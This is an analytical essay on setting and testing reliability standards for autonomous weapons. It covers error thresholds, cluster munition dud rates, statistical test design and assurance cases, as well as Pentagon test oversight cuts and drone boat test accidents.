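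Nathan Wood, who writes on the ethics of military technology, argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that some weapons "predictably misbehave". An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in front of it and usually cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If it hits a civilian transmitter, Wood blames the person who fired it there, not the missile. The reliability requirement should still count the strike as a wrong engagement, even if Wood's way of assigning blame may be fair, because otherwise a type of missile that regularly hit civilian transmitters could be rated perfectly reliable.

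Wood mainly argues that reliability depends on the user as well as the surroundings. In a desert, a marine who keeps sand out of a rifle will get better results than a novice. The conditions of use should therefore include the crew's training and the maintenance schedule as well as the weather.

Wood also holds that a system must be predictable to be reliable, but this need not mean predicting each outcome. Wood compares opaque software to combat dogs, whose handlers can rely on them without knowing exactly how they will react.

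### One threshold, two errors

The developers set a threshold, which is the recognition score an object must reach before the weapon may attack it. Some tanks score low because trees half hide them, and some tractors score high, so no threshold separates the two groups perfectly. Raising the threshold prevents some wrong engagements but makes the weapon miss more targets, and lowering it does the opposite. A better sensor or model can reduce both errors at once.

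The trade-off matters most when targets are rare. Suppose the drone is as accurate as the detector in the label-shift example, finding 95% of the targets and mistaking 2% of the other vehicles for targets. If 20 out of 1,000 vehicles are targets, it attacks 19 of them and wrongly attacks about 20 other vehicles (2% of 980). The table adds two other thresholds, with invented but plausible error rates.

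| Score needed to attack | Targets found | Other vehicles misjudged | Correct attacks | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99% | 5% | about 20 | 49 |
| 0.90 | 95% | 2% | 19 | about 20 |
| 0.97 | 80% | 0.5% | 16 | about 5 |

Moving from the middle row to the bottom one means missing three more targets but sparing about 15 other vehicles. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the three missed vehicles might do and who is in the other 15. The recogniser's developers cannot judge that.

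A reviewer can also work backwards from an acceptable result. Let p be the share of vehicles that are targets, d the share of targets that the drone finds, and w the largest acceptable share of attacks that are wrong. The drone may then misjudge at most this share of non-targets:

f = d × p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w)

If no more than one attack in twenty may be wrong, w is 0.05, and with p at 0.02 and d at 0.95, f is about 0.001. The drone can therefore misjudge at most about one non-target in 1,000, which means it must make this mistake about twenty times less often than the drone in the middle row. If only two vehicles in 1,000 are targets, the limit falls to about one in 10,000. The same drone could therefore meet the requirement near the front line but fail it on a road far behind the line, where a smaller share of vehicles are targets.

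The limit has to be defined either per vehicle or per look at a vehicle. If each look has a 2% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten looks is 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Errors in successive looks at the same tractor are not independent, so the true figure would probably be between 2% and 18%.

### When every copy fails together

Suppose an army flies 1,000 identical drones every day, and each has a 1% chance per day of making a wrong engagement. If the errors are independent, about ten drones will err each day, and usually between four and sixteen. But if the errors all come from a software fault triggered by a certain kind of haze, which occurs on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 drones will err on that day and none will on the other 99. The average is ten errors a day either way, so a requirement that limits only the average would treat both cases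 the same.

A reviewer can set a separate error limit for each condition, so that good results in clear air cannot offset bad ones in haze. For conditions that nobody has thought of, the reviewer can limit what Scharre calls the damage potential, the harm that the weapons can do before an operator corrects them. If each drone carries one missile and the army launches 20 at a time, checking the results before the next launch, a shared fault can cause at most 20 wrong engagements before the first check. This rules out the mass attack for which the army may have bought 1,000 drones.

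### Who decides what is tolerable

This arithmetic does not determine how many wrong engagements are acceptable. Blanchard and colleagues would start from the likelihood and severity of the harm, and the strength of the evidence for each. They cite a principle from British safety law that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". It sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable, and tolerable risks must still be reduced as far as is practicable. A weapon could therefore meet its numerical limit and still need a cheap improvement that would prevent more errors.

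The limits also depend on how much risk a community is willing to take. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum of many interested parties to decide this, but admit that it is hard to say who belongs to the community when a weapon crosses borders. The people most exposed to the errors often live in a different country from the people who set the limits.

### Matching a trained human

The most common proposal is that a weapon should perform as well as a trained person would in the same situation, which avoids setting an arbitrary number. The Lords committee also called for benchmarks against human-operated systems.

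Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, bases a version of this on the laws of war. These laws require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and refrain from attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. They do not forbid every attack that is likely to kill civilians, and they judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time. Wood concludes that a machine that checks uniforms need only do as well as a soldier in a similar position, and thinks machines already can. The landmine detectors lost accuracy between Italy and the United States, which suggests that such a claim should specify where it applies.

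Wood's best example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilian staff inside. A guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. The drone is terrible at recognising civilians and would exceed almost any fixed limit on wrong engagements. But a reviewer who rejected it for that reason would leave the commander with the bomb, which kills more civilians.

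Critics can object that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, whereas the drone selects them as targets. Wood replies that the drone is not an agent and only carries out a process, and that the commander has aimed both weapons at the command centre. This reply is persuasive for a drone confined to one building, but much less so for one that searches a long road, where there may be no single military objective to aim at. On such a road, the alternative is often a pilot who looks at the tractor and does not fire, so each of the drone's mistakes adds a death instead of replacing one.

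The human standard also depends on which human the reviewer chooses. Wood points out that infantry clearing a trench can see who is wounded and unable to fight, while the crew of a fast jet cannot, and that the law expects less of the crew. A manufacturer could exploit this by comparing a drone that hovers 20 metres from a person with a pilot who passes at high speed. The fair comparison is with a person who has the drone's view and as much time as the drone could safely take. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* adds that reviewers should compare people using the autonomous weapon with people using ordinary ones, because a careful crew can keep a limited machine out of places where it fails.

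### Better than a human

Matching a person's error rate is not enough if the machine attacks far more often. Suppose pilots make 100 attacks a month and 2% are wrong, which is two wrong attacks. A fleet of drones that makes 2,000 attacks a month with the same error rate makes 40 wrong attacks. To keep the total at two, the fleet would need an error rate of 0.1%.

Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025) makes the same calculation for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets over an area. At a 10% failure rate, 500 missiles with one warhead each would leave 50 unexploded warheads, while 500 missiles carrying 950 bomblets each would leave 47,500 unexploded bomblets.

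A machine may also be able to meet a stricter standard. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood summarises supporters' argument that a robot need not protect itself, so it can take more risks and gather more information before it fires. A soldier who thinks a stranger is reaching for a gun may have a second to decide, but a drone can wait because the army can accept losing it.

There are two good objections to holding machines to a stricter standard than soldiers. Extra attacks do not always cause extra harm, because some replace artillery fire that would have killed more people. Engineers can also correct a fault in every copy of a weapon once they find it, which is much easier than changing the habits of a thousand soldiers. But someone has to notice the fault first, so the case for a stricter standard is strongest for weapons that many units use at once and that send back little information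 about what they hit.

### Judgements that resist a number

Some critics reject any numerical standard because they think the task requires human judgement. Laura Nolan, a software engineer who campaigns with Stop Killer Robots, told the Lords committee that it was "absolutely impossible" for a weapon to determine whether an attack is proportionate, because a weapon in the field cannot establish the strategic value of what it attacks (Computer Weekly, *AI can never be given control over combat decisions, Lords told*). Taniel Yusef, a visiting researcher at Cambridge, described an image classifier that had labelled a cat as a dog. When a peer said that people make this mistake too, and that he had recently done so himself, Yusef replied that he had not shot the animal.

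Nolan is right that a recogniser's score contains nothing about military value, and a lower error rate would not change that. But commanders can weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage before launch, and to estimate those deaths they need to know roughly how often the weapon attacks the wrong thing. Nolan would reply that commanders cannot foresee the effects of an attack whose time and place they do not control. That is a strong argument for short missions in small areas, where they can foresee those effects.

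Surrender is a different problem because it happens in view of the weapon's sensors. Critics say a machine would have to read intentions to recognise it. Wood answers that the law protects people who clearly express an intention to surrender, for example by laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that software can learn to recognise such gestures. Some South Korean sentry guns reportedly already do this. Wood concedes that other cases are harder, particularly in civil wars, where a lookout with a mobile phone may be taking part in the fighting. A cautious program would treat such people as civilians until it had conclusive evidence that they were taking part.

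If Wood is right, surrender needs its own error limit, because it is rare. Suppose a weapon attacks all 200 enemy soldiers it meets, one of whom is surrendering. It has made the correct choice 99.5% of the time, but it has attacked the only soldier who surrendered.

### The 1% limit on bomblets

American policy on cluster munitions has used a numerical limit since 2001, when Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that new bomblets work at least 99% of the time. Bomblets that fail to explode, known as duds, can kill people years later. Human Rights Watch's *Time to Take Stock* notes that the order exempted bomblets already in store. In 2008 Robert Gates, then Defense Secretary, extended the limit to use and barred American forces from firing older types with a dud rate above 1% after the end of 2018. According to Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2019), nobody could waive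 this rule.

The Pentagon abandoned the deadline in November 2017, a little over a year before it would have taken effect. Officials cited new threats and years of too little spending on replacements. Commanders may now use the older bomblets in extreme situations, and the Pentagon will keep them until it has enough better ones. The 1% limit still applies to new purchases, but The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know About the US Military’s New Cluster Munition Policy* explains that bomblets that exceed it also qualify if they disarm or destroy themselves within 15 minutes. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch's *US Central Command Contradicts Cluster Munition Policy* still described the 2017 policy as the most recent.

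The limit affected what the army bought. In December 2008 it decided to stop buying one rocket warhead because up to 5% of its bomblets were duds. The new XM1208 artillery shell is designed to have a dud rate below 1%, but Responsible Statecraft reports that nobody has disclosed how often its bomblets fail in practice.

The best evidence on how such a figure compares with actual failures in war comes from the M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet with a self-destruct device that many governments regarded as the most reliable available. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) reports that British commanders in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. At that rate, the 102,802 bomblets their guns fired would have left about 760 duds. A bomb disposal expert who worked there recalled two to four duds from each shell of 49 bomblets, which would mean about 4,000 to 8,000 in total.

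King and colleagues had better data from southern Lebanon, where Israel fired M85s in 2006. At three sites they examined in detail, the failure rates were 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%, although the ground was mostly hard and the bomblets fairly new. They left out shells that had not opened properly, and including them would have raised the rates. But they could study only places where somebody had already reported duds, so 10% may be too high as an average for the whole campaign. It would have to be ten times too high for the 1% claim to be right, and later British and Norwegian tests also found rates above 1%.

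The definition of failure made the reported failure rate look even lower. Some sources gave the M85 a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06% by leaving out duds that had not armed, but King and colleagues describe tests in which forces like those of rough handling armed such bomblets and set them off. A 2009 American export law has a similar gap. It requires a dud rate of no more than 1% "across the range of intended operational environments", which states the conditions well, but it counts only bomblets that fail "after arming".

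Israel fired some four million bomblets of all types into southern Lebanon, so even a true dud rate of 1% would have left about 40,000 duds there. A maximum dud rate limits the total harm only if there is also a limit on how many weapons an army fires.

A dud is also much easier to count than a wrong engagement. It lies on the ground until someone finds it, and it has clearly failed to explode, whereas investigators may be unable to tell whether a burnt-out truck was carrying ammunition or flour. If specialists could be wrong by a factor of ten about bomblets, a reviewer should be wary of a similar figure for a weapon that recognises targets. The reviewer should also decide in advance what happens if no weapon meets the limit by the deadline, since that is how the Pentagon's rule on use ended.

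The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most cluster munitions and exempts some based on design features, such as the ability to detect and engage a single target, rather than on their failure rate. Comparable rules for autonomous weapons could limit how many missiles a weapon carries and how long it can fly. An inspector could check both without knowing the weapon's error rate.

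## Testing a weapon and calculating the margin of error

A limit such as one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-target vehicles defines what testers should count, but not how to arrange the tests or how many vehicles to include. Testers need both to find faults and to estimate the failure rate. To find faults, they choose the conditions in which the drone is most likely to fail, so a high failure count means the tests are working well. To estimate the failure rate, they use conditions in the proportions they expect in service. They should keep the two sets of results separate, because a combined failure rate would not be accurate for either set of conditions.

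### Choosing the test conditions

Engineers call the mix of conditions they expect in service the operational profile. The computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that a sound estimate needs tests drawn at random from this profile, and that using the system "randomly" does not achieve this. Testers who fly whenever the range is free and the weather is good will collect a lot of easy trials. For the drone that searches a road, testers might expect 60% of the non-target vehicles to be on open road, 30% in villages and 10% against a low sun, and choose test flights at random in those proportions.

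Random sampling produces few tests of rare conditions. If low sun accounts for a tenth of expected use, a test with 300 vehicles would include only about 30 against a low sun. Even if the drone judged all 30 correctly, its true error rate in that light could be as high as 9.5%. Testers can add flights in low sun if they then weight the results to match expected use. Suppose they test equal numbers of vehicles in low sun and in other light, and the drone misjudges 8% of the first group and 0.5% of the second. The plain average is 4.25%, but the weighted estimate for service is 0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 0.5%, or 1.25%.

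Combinations of conditions are harder to cover. Five factors, such as light, distance, speed, background and vehicle type, with four settings each, produce 1,024 combinations. Sixteen well-chosen flights can still include every pair of settings at least once. They will reveal many faults that two conditions cause together, but can miss those that need three. They also don't give a failure rate, because they don't match how often each condition occurs in service. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of American weapons in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) recommends this kind of statistical planning to learn the most from scarce test resources.

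Observers must also judge correctly whether each trial succeeded. If they miss one wrong engagement in five, trials that seem to show an error rate below 1% show only that it is below 1.25%.

### Testing the recogniser, then the weapon

Muffy Calder told the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023) that testers have to examine the AI component by itself and then the larger system around it. The component is quick to test, since a computer can label thousands of pictures overnight. The main precaution is to test it on pictures that the developers have never seen. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves. It shares no items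 with the others and includes both familiar and unfamiliar examples.

Even a secret test set becomes less reliable if developers repeatedly see their scores on it. Suppose twenty versions of a recogniser all have a true error rate of 2%. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the twenty will typically have an error rate of about 1% on 500 pictures by luck alone, and a developer who picks that version will think it makes half as many errors as it really does. According to the manual, the secret set should grow over time, which helps if the final test uses pictures that played no part in choosing the version.

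A model that scores well on pictures may still perform poorly in a weapon. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with performance in operations. One reason is that developers often compress a model to fit on the drone's own computer, and the compressed model may behave differently.

Tests also need to account for the crew. Gopal Ramchurn told the Lords that existing test frameworks do not suit AI that works alongside people, and blamed human error for most crashes of Watchkeeper, a British Army drone. Under the American manual, testers assess whether users can predict what the system will do and notice when it does something unexpected. Such a test means little if the manufacturer's pilots fly the drone, so ordinary soldiers with the usual training should fly it.

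A successful demonstration can also make a weapon seem more reliable than it is. Armed forces often grade new technology on a readiness scale from 1 to 9, and a prototype that works in an operational environment reaches level 7. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that an AI model can reach this level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They think such a system may need thousands of simulated flights or other test cases before anyone has good reason to trust it.

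### What simulation can add

DOT&E's annual report states that live testing across all combat scenarios "is simply not feasible". In simulation, testers can create rare or dangerous situations, such as a radio link failing over a crowded road, and repeat them as often as they like without putting anyone at risk.

However, these results apply only to the simulator. A million faultless simulated engagements would show that the drone fails fewer than about three times per million in the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a kind of heat haze that spoils one real engagement in 200, the million runs won't reveal those failures. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, which engineers checked against 20 requirements. Some that the arm seemed to meet in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

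Testers can check a simulator by using it to predict the results of real flights. Suppose it predicts a 1% error rate in low sun, and the drone then makes six errors with 100 real vehicles. The simulator is almost certainly wrong, because a true rate of 1% would produce six or more errors less than once in 1,000 such tests. If the drone instead makes no errors with 50 vehicles, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, so a small number of error-free flights does little to confirm the simulator's prediction.

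### Outsiders and retesting

Jurriaan van Diggelen recommended outside testers to the Lords. These testers, often called a red team, look for faults and deliberately choose hard cases, so the failures they find should not count towards the estimated failure rate. If they find none, the reviewer should ask how long they looked and what they tried.

The American manual lists automated methods that can help testers. Fuzz testing feeds a program random and unexpected inputs. In differential testing, testers give the same input to several similar programs and investigate any differences in the output. If two recognisers label the same vehicle differently, testers know that at least one is wrong, even if they don't know the right answer. But the method misses an error that both programs make.

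After every change to the weapon, testers repeat the old tests to see whether anything has stopped working. The manual requires programme managers to decide in advance which events after delivery will trigger new tests. A new sensor or data feed is an obvious trigger. Retraining is another, even on identical data, because two training runs with the same inputs can produce different models, according to the manual.

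### How many faultless trials are enough

Let R be the reliability that testers want to demonstrate, meaning the probability that a single trial succeeds. If the trials are independent, a weapon with reliability R will get through n trials without a failure with probability Rⁿ. A less reliable weapon has a smaller chance. Testers want this chance of passing by luck to be no more than 1 − C, where C is the confidence level:

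Rⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the number of faultless trials:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Testers need 299 trials without a failure to show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, because the number of trials must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(0.99), which is 298.07. To show 99.9% reliability at the same confidence, they need 2,995.

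| Reliability to show | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 99.99% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Raising the confidence level requires relatively few extra trials, but each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, requires ten times as many. If a weapon completes n trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 100 perfect trials show only that it is below about 3%. This figure is the confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results at the stated level of confidence.

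Each non-target vehicle counts as one trial. To show that it meets the limit of one wrong engagement per 1,000 non-target vehicles, the drone would have to assess 2,995 without choosing to attack any. For the stricter limit of one in 10,000, which suited a road far behind the front, it would have to assess nearly 30,000. These trials don't require firing missiles, since the drone can record the attacks it would have made, but the release mechanism and the missile then need separate tests.

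The 95% means that a weapon just short of the requirement would pass about one time in twenty, not that a weapon that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. A manufacturer who could retake the test in secret would eventually pass with a weapon that falls just short, so a reviewer needs to know about every attempt.

The test can also reject weapons that meet a 99% reliability requirement. A weapon with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate allowed, will still fail at least once in 299 trials about a quarter of the time. With a true failure rate of 0.5%, it will fail at least once 78% of the time. Longer tests that allow a few failures are less likely to reject such weapons.

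### Two failures in a hundred

Suppose a weapon fails twice in 100 trials. The estimated failure rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be much lower or higher. If it were 7%, the chance of two or fewer failures would be about 2.5%. If it were 0.24%, the chance of two or more would also be about 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.2% to 7%. A reviewer who cares only about the upper limit can allow the whole 5% chance of error at that end, which lowers the limit to 6.2%.

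Such ranges make it hard to compare weapons. Another weapon with no failures in 50 trials has an upper confidence bound of 5.8% on its failure rate, almost the same as this one's, even though its test record looks perfect by comparison.

A test plan can allow for failures if testers set the number beforehand. To show 99% reliability at 95% confidence, they need 473 trials if they allow one failure and 628 if they allow two. They cannot plan 299 trials with no failures allowed, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, because a weapon with exactly 99% reliability would then have two chances to pass, raising its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

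The increase from 299 to 473 tests is manageable. Bloomfield and Rushby call the number of tests needed once failures occur "astronomical", which is true of the extreme reliabilities they mostly discuss. Engineers will also want to fix the fault, and this usually adds a larger burden because the repaired weapon is a new, untested version.

### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that the weapon stays the same throughout, and that the test conditions represent those in service. Real tests often break all three assumptions.

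Flights on the same day share the weather, the crew and often the same few vehicles. If an army makes 300 flights over ten days and all of them succeed, it has tested the weapon in only ten days' weather. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per day and ρ is the correlation between two trials on the same day. With 30 flights a day and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 flights count as about 77 independent ones. This raises the upper confidence bound on the failure rate from 1% to nearly 4%. Video inflates the number of trials even more, because 3,000 frames of one parked tractor amount to little more than one trial.

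Updating the software mid-test breaks the assumption that the weapon stays the same. If testers collect 299 faultless trials across three successive versions, and only the last 100 used the version they mean to deliver, they can claim a failure rate below 3% for that version, not below 1%. A weapon can also change without an update, as when its sensors age or errors build up while it runs. A thousand one-hour tests would not reveal a fault that appears on the second day of continuous running. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to rule out faults that build up in this way, like the one that ruined the Patriot's tracking at Dhahran.

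Representative test conditions are the hardest requirement to guarantee, because testers must predict where the army will fight and what the enemy will do. Running more trials in the wrong conditions narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct the estimate. The landmine detectors that did well in Italy and worse in the United States, for example, would have passed a long test in Italy.

### Borrowing evidence from earlier tests

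Armies usually know something about a weapon before they test it. A Bayesian estimate combines that knowledge with the new test results. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate seemed before the test, and updates it after every trial.

If every rate from 0 to 100% seems equally plausible at first, then after n faultless trials the probability that the reliability exceeds R is 1 − Rⁿ⁺¹. For 99% reliability and 95% probability, this requires 298 trials, one fewer than before. A more informative prior can reduce the number further. Suppose the previous version of the drone completed 400 faultless trials. If testers count each one as though the new version had flown it, the probability that the new version is at least 99% reliable is 98% before it has flown at all. If they give the old trials half weight, they need 98 faultless trials of the new version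 to reach 95%.

The weight given to the old trials can decide the result. Suppose the new version fails twice in its first 50 trials. The Bayesian estimate of its failure rate is 5.8% from those trials alone but 0.7% if the 400 old trials are included at full weight, so the old version's good record could hide a new fault.

A simple check would have shown that the records probably should not be combined. If the two versions were equally reliable, both failures would fall among the 50 new trials by chance only about once in 80 times. The reviewer should insist that testers decide how much weight to give the old evidence before the new trials begin, and ask for the result without that evidence. If the weapon passes only with the old evidence, its approval depends on how similar the two versions are, and the developers have to justify that similarity separately.

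### Where testing runs out

In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that after a period of faultless operation, and with no other information, the chance of another faultless period of the same length is only about one half. The Bayesian formula for trials gives nearly the same answer, with a probability of (n + 1)/(2n + 1) that n successes will be followed by n more. A drone that has passed the 299-trial test therefore has about an even chance of failing at least once in its next 299 engagements.

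Aviation authorities set a far stricter standard. They want catastrophic failures to be so rare that none should occur in the whole life of an aircraft type, which means about one per billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that redundancy does not shorten testing, because nobody can demonstrate that two programs fail independently without observing the pair for as long as the original test would have taken. If the failures were independent, two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours should both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. However, separate teams of programmers tend to make similar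 mistakes on the hard parts of a problem.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the zero-failure calculation to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years, and the developers would have changed the software many times by then.

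A test range can supply 2,995 vehicles, but that may be too few for a weapon used in large numbers. If an army buys 1,000 drones and each encounters 100 non-target vehicles a day, the fleet has 100,000 chances for error daily. An error rate of one in 1,000 would then produce 100 wrong engagements a day. To keep the fleet to one a month, the army would need an error rate of one in three million, and testers would need about nine million faultless trials to show it. For any weapon used on this scale, the Lords committee is right to doubt that exhaustive testing is possible.

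### The assurance case

Airliners are nevertheless very safe, and regulators do approve them. In a paper revised in June 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation relies on both testing and close study of the design. Engineers study the design closely enough to justify believing that it contains few or no serious faults, and testing then adds to that belief.

They set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument made up of claims, the evidence for them, and the steps that connect the two. A case for the drone might begin with the claim that it will not attack outside the permitted area. That claim rests on three narrower ones: that the drone measures its position to within 20 metres, that the software checks this position immediately before firing, and that a failed check blocks the firing circuit. Test data support the claim about position, while a mathematical proof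 might support the one about software. A critic can challenge any step, for example by asking what happens when the drone loses its satellite signal.

Engineers first search the design for hazards by asking what would happen if each output were late, wrong or missing. They turn the answers into requirements, then check that the specification meets those requirements, that the finished system matches the specification, and that any extra parts, such as unused functions in a software library, can do no harm.

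Bloomfield and Rushby quantify the value of this understanding. After n hours without failure, a system is likely to run for another 10n without failure if analysts were already 95% confident that it contained no faults. Without that confidence, it has only an even chance of running for n more. Nearly all the benefit comes from the analysts' prior confidence, though. Under the most pessimistic assumption about the other 5%, the chance of another 10n hours without failure is about 96%, barely above the 95% they started with. With only 50% confidence at the start, it would be about 60%.

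This tenfold gain lets operators build up evidence in stages. A system that must eventually run for a billion hours might run for only 100,000 in its first year, when few copies exist. Testers would then need 10,000 faultless hours before launch, and each year of service would supply the evidence for the next. Bloomfield and Rushby concede to a critic, Philip Koopman, that early users bear more risk under this scheme. With a weapon, that risk also falls on bystanders who never agreed to it. The scheme also needs an honest record of every failure. Airlines must report their incidents, but an army's record may be incomplete because it may never find out what a drone hit.

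This is little help with a learned recogniser, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes, so nobody can be 95% confident that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is infeasible at present to understand machine learning well enough for such confidence. They would trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler, conventional parts that can block a bad action. They contrast this with trying to make the AI itself trustworthy through careful training and examination, but accept that many systems will need both approaches.

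A conventional software guard can check a drone's position, the time and the number of missiles it has fired, but not whether the vehicle below is a tractor, because that depends on the learned component's perception. An assurance case can therefore give strong support to claims about where and when a weapon will attack, but much weaker support to claims about what it will attack. A reviewer should rely most on limits on area, duration and ammunition, which engineers can assure.

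An assurance case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although it had an approved safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the case had generally assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby want somebody to argue against every case, which is a good rule if that person does not work for the manufacturer.

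### American test rules

The Pentagon's December 2024 manual follows much of the procedure described above. It requires programmes to test the AI model as part of the whole system, with its human users, but testing the model separately is optional. Programmes must also describe how they will use simulation and explain how field conditions could push the system outside its expected limits. After delivery, testers must support monitoring of the weapon, including ways to detect drift in its input data and to return to an earlier version if the new one malfunctions.

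The manual tells testers to measure accuracy, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of targets found), but it leaves each programme to choose its metrics and requirements. A programme with a lax requirement could therefore follow every step and still field a weapon that makes many mistakes.

The manual also has a large gap because it expressly excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It mainly covers supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The Department of Defense promised to add the excluded methods when ways of testing them mature. For example, the manual covers a drone's vehicle recognition if the model was trained on labelled pictures, but it has no procedure for a search pattern the drone learned through reinforcement learning.

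The Department of Defense has separate guidebooks for tests earlier in development, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a volume on autonomous systems finished that September (Department of Defense, 2025). More changes are likely, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals to speed up the delivery of weapons. It wants to combine tests by contractors, developers and operational testers, and to use data from all of them. That would provide more trials, but many would come from earlier versions of a weapon and from people with an interest in the result, so testers in almost every programme would have to decide how much weight to give old evidence.

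### A smaller test office

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over poorly tested weapons, to give lawmakers and the defence secretary an independent view. The armed services run the tests, and DOT&E oversees them. On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and end its contractor support. He argued that it had redundant functions not required by law, and expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

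Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office was cut from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30. The main source for the effects of the cut is *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress. The audit's table of posts adds up to only 89 before the cut, so the exact size of the reduction is unclear. By January 2026, the office was back up to 45 posts.

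The number of weapon programmes under its oversight fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon cancelled or merged some of them. Its staff shrank much more sharply, and the remaining officers told GAO they had to take on more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor that managed it had to stop work.

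DOT&E oversees few fast-track programmes, which skip some of the usual steps. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), cites GAO's count that DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 in February 2026. Officers worried that the services might use the fast track to avoid operational tests. That matters for autonomous weapons because armies want each retrained version quickly.

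GAO describes a higher risk of hidden shortcomings but identifies no weapon that reached soldiers with a dangerous fault because of the cuts. Former officials quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) thought the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. Their view is plausible for a tank or a truck, because the service that buys it has its own troops ride in it and so has a strong reason to test it well. That incentive is weaker for a drone whose errors mainly harm people outside the service, so an independent check is more valuable.

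DOT&E's published findings have also become harder to obtain. In the summer of 2026 the office removed its annual reports from its public website, including ones that had been available for years. According to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said adversaries could use AI to assemble detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is reasonable, since a list of the conditions in which a weapon fails would help an enemy. But the number of trials, the number of failures and the software version reveal much less, and they are nearly all an outsider needs to calculate a confidence bound.

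## Comparing test results with trials and combat

Since the Pentagon took its test reports off the public web, outsiders have learned how autonomous systems perform mainly from press investigations, leaked documents, company statements and wreckage. A reviewer should read this material alongside a weapon's test results, because it can reveal conditions that the testers left out. Much of the material concerns drones and boats that are only partly autonomous, and many of their failures had nothing to do with autonomy.

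### Drone boats off California

In July 2025 a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off the California coast. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat hit it from the side, jumped over its deck and crashed back into the water. The two boats came from rival manufacturers, Saronic and BlackSea. A Reuters investigation, carried by TRT World, made the collision public.

A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat that was towing it. The captain ended up in the water but declined medical attention after the rescue. The AI Incident Database dates this accident to 23 June and cites a report that the Navy stopped the test early and called the Coast Guard for help.

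One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error. The boats' onboard systems had failed to communicate properly with separately supplied autonomy software, which is an integration fault. The Navy and both manufacturers declined to comment. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. Reuters did not report that the company's software caused either accident.

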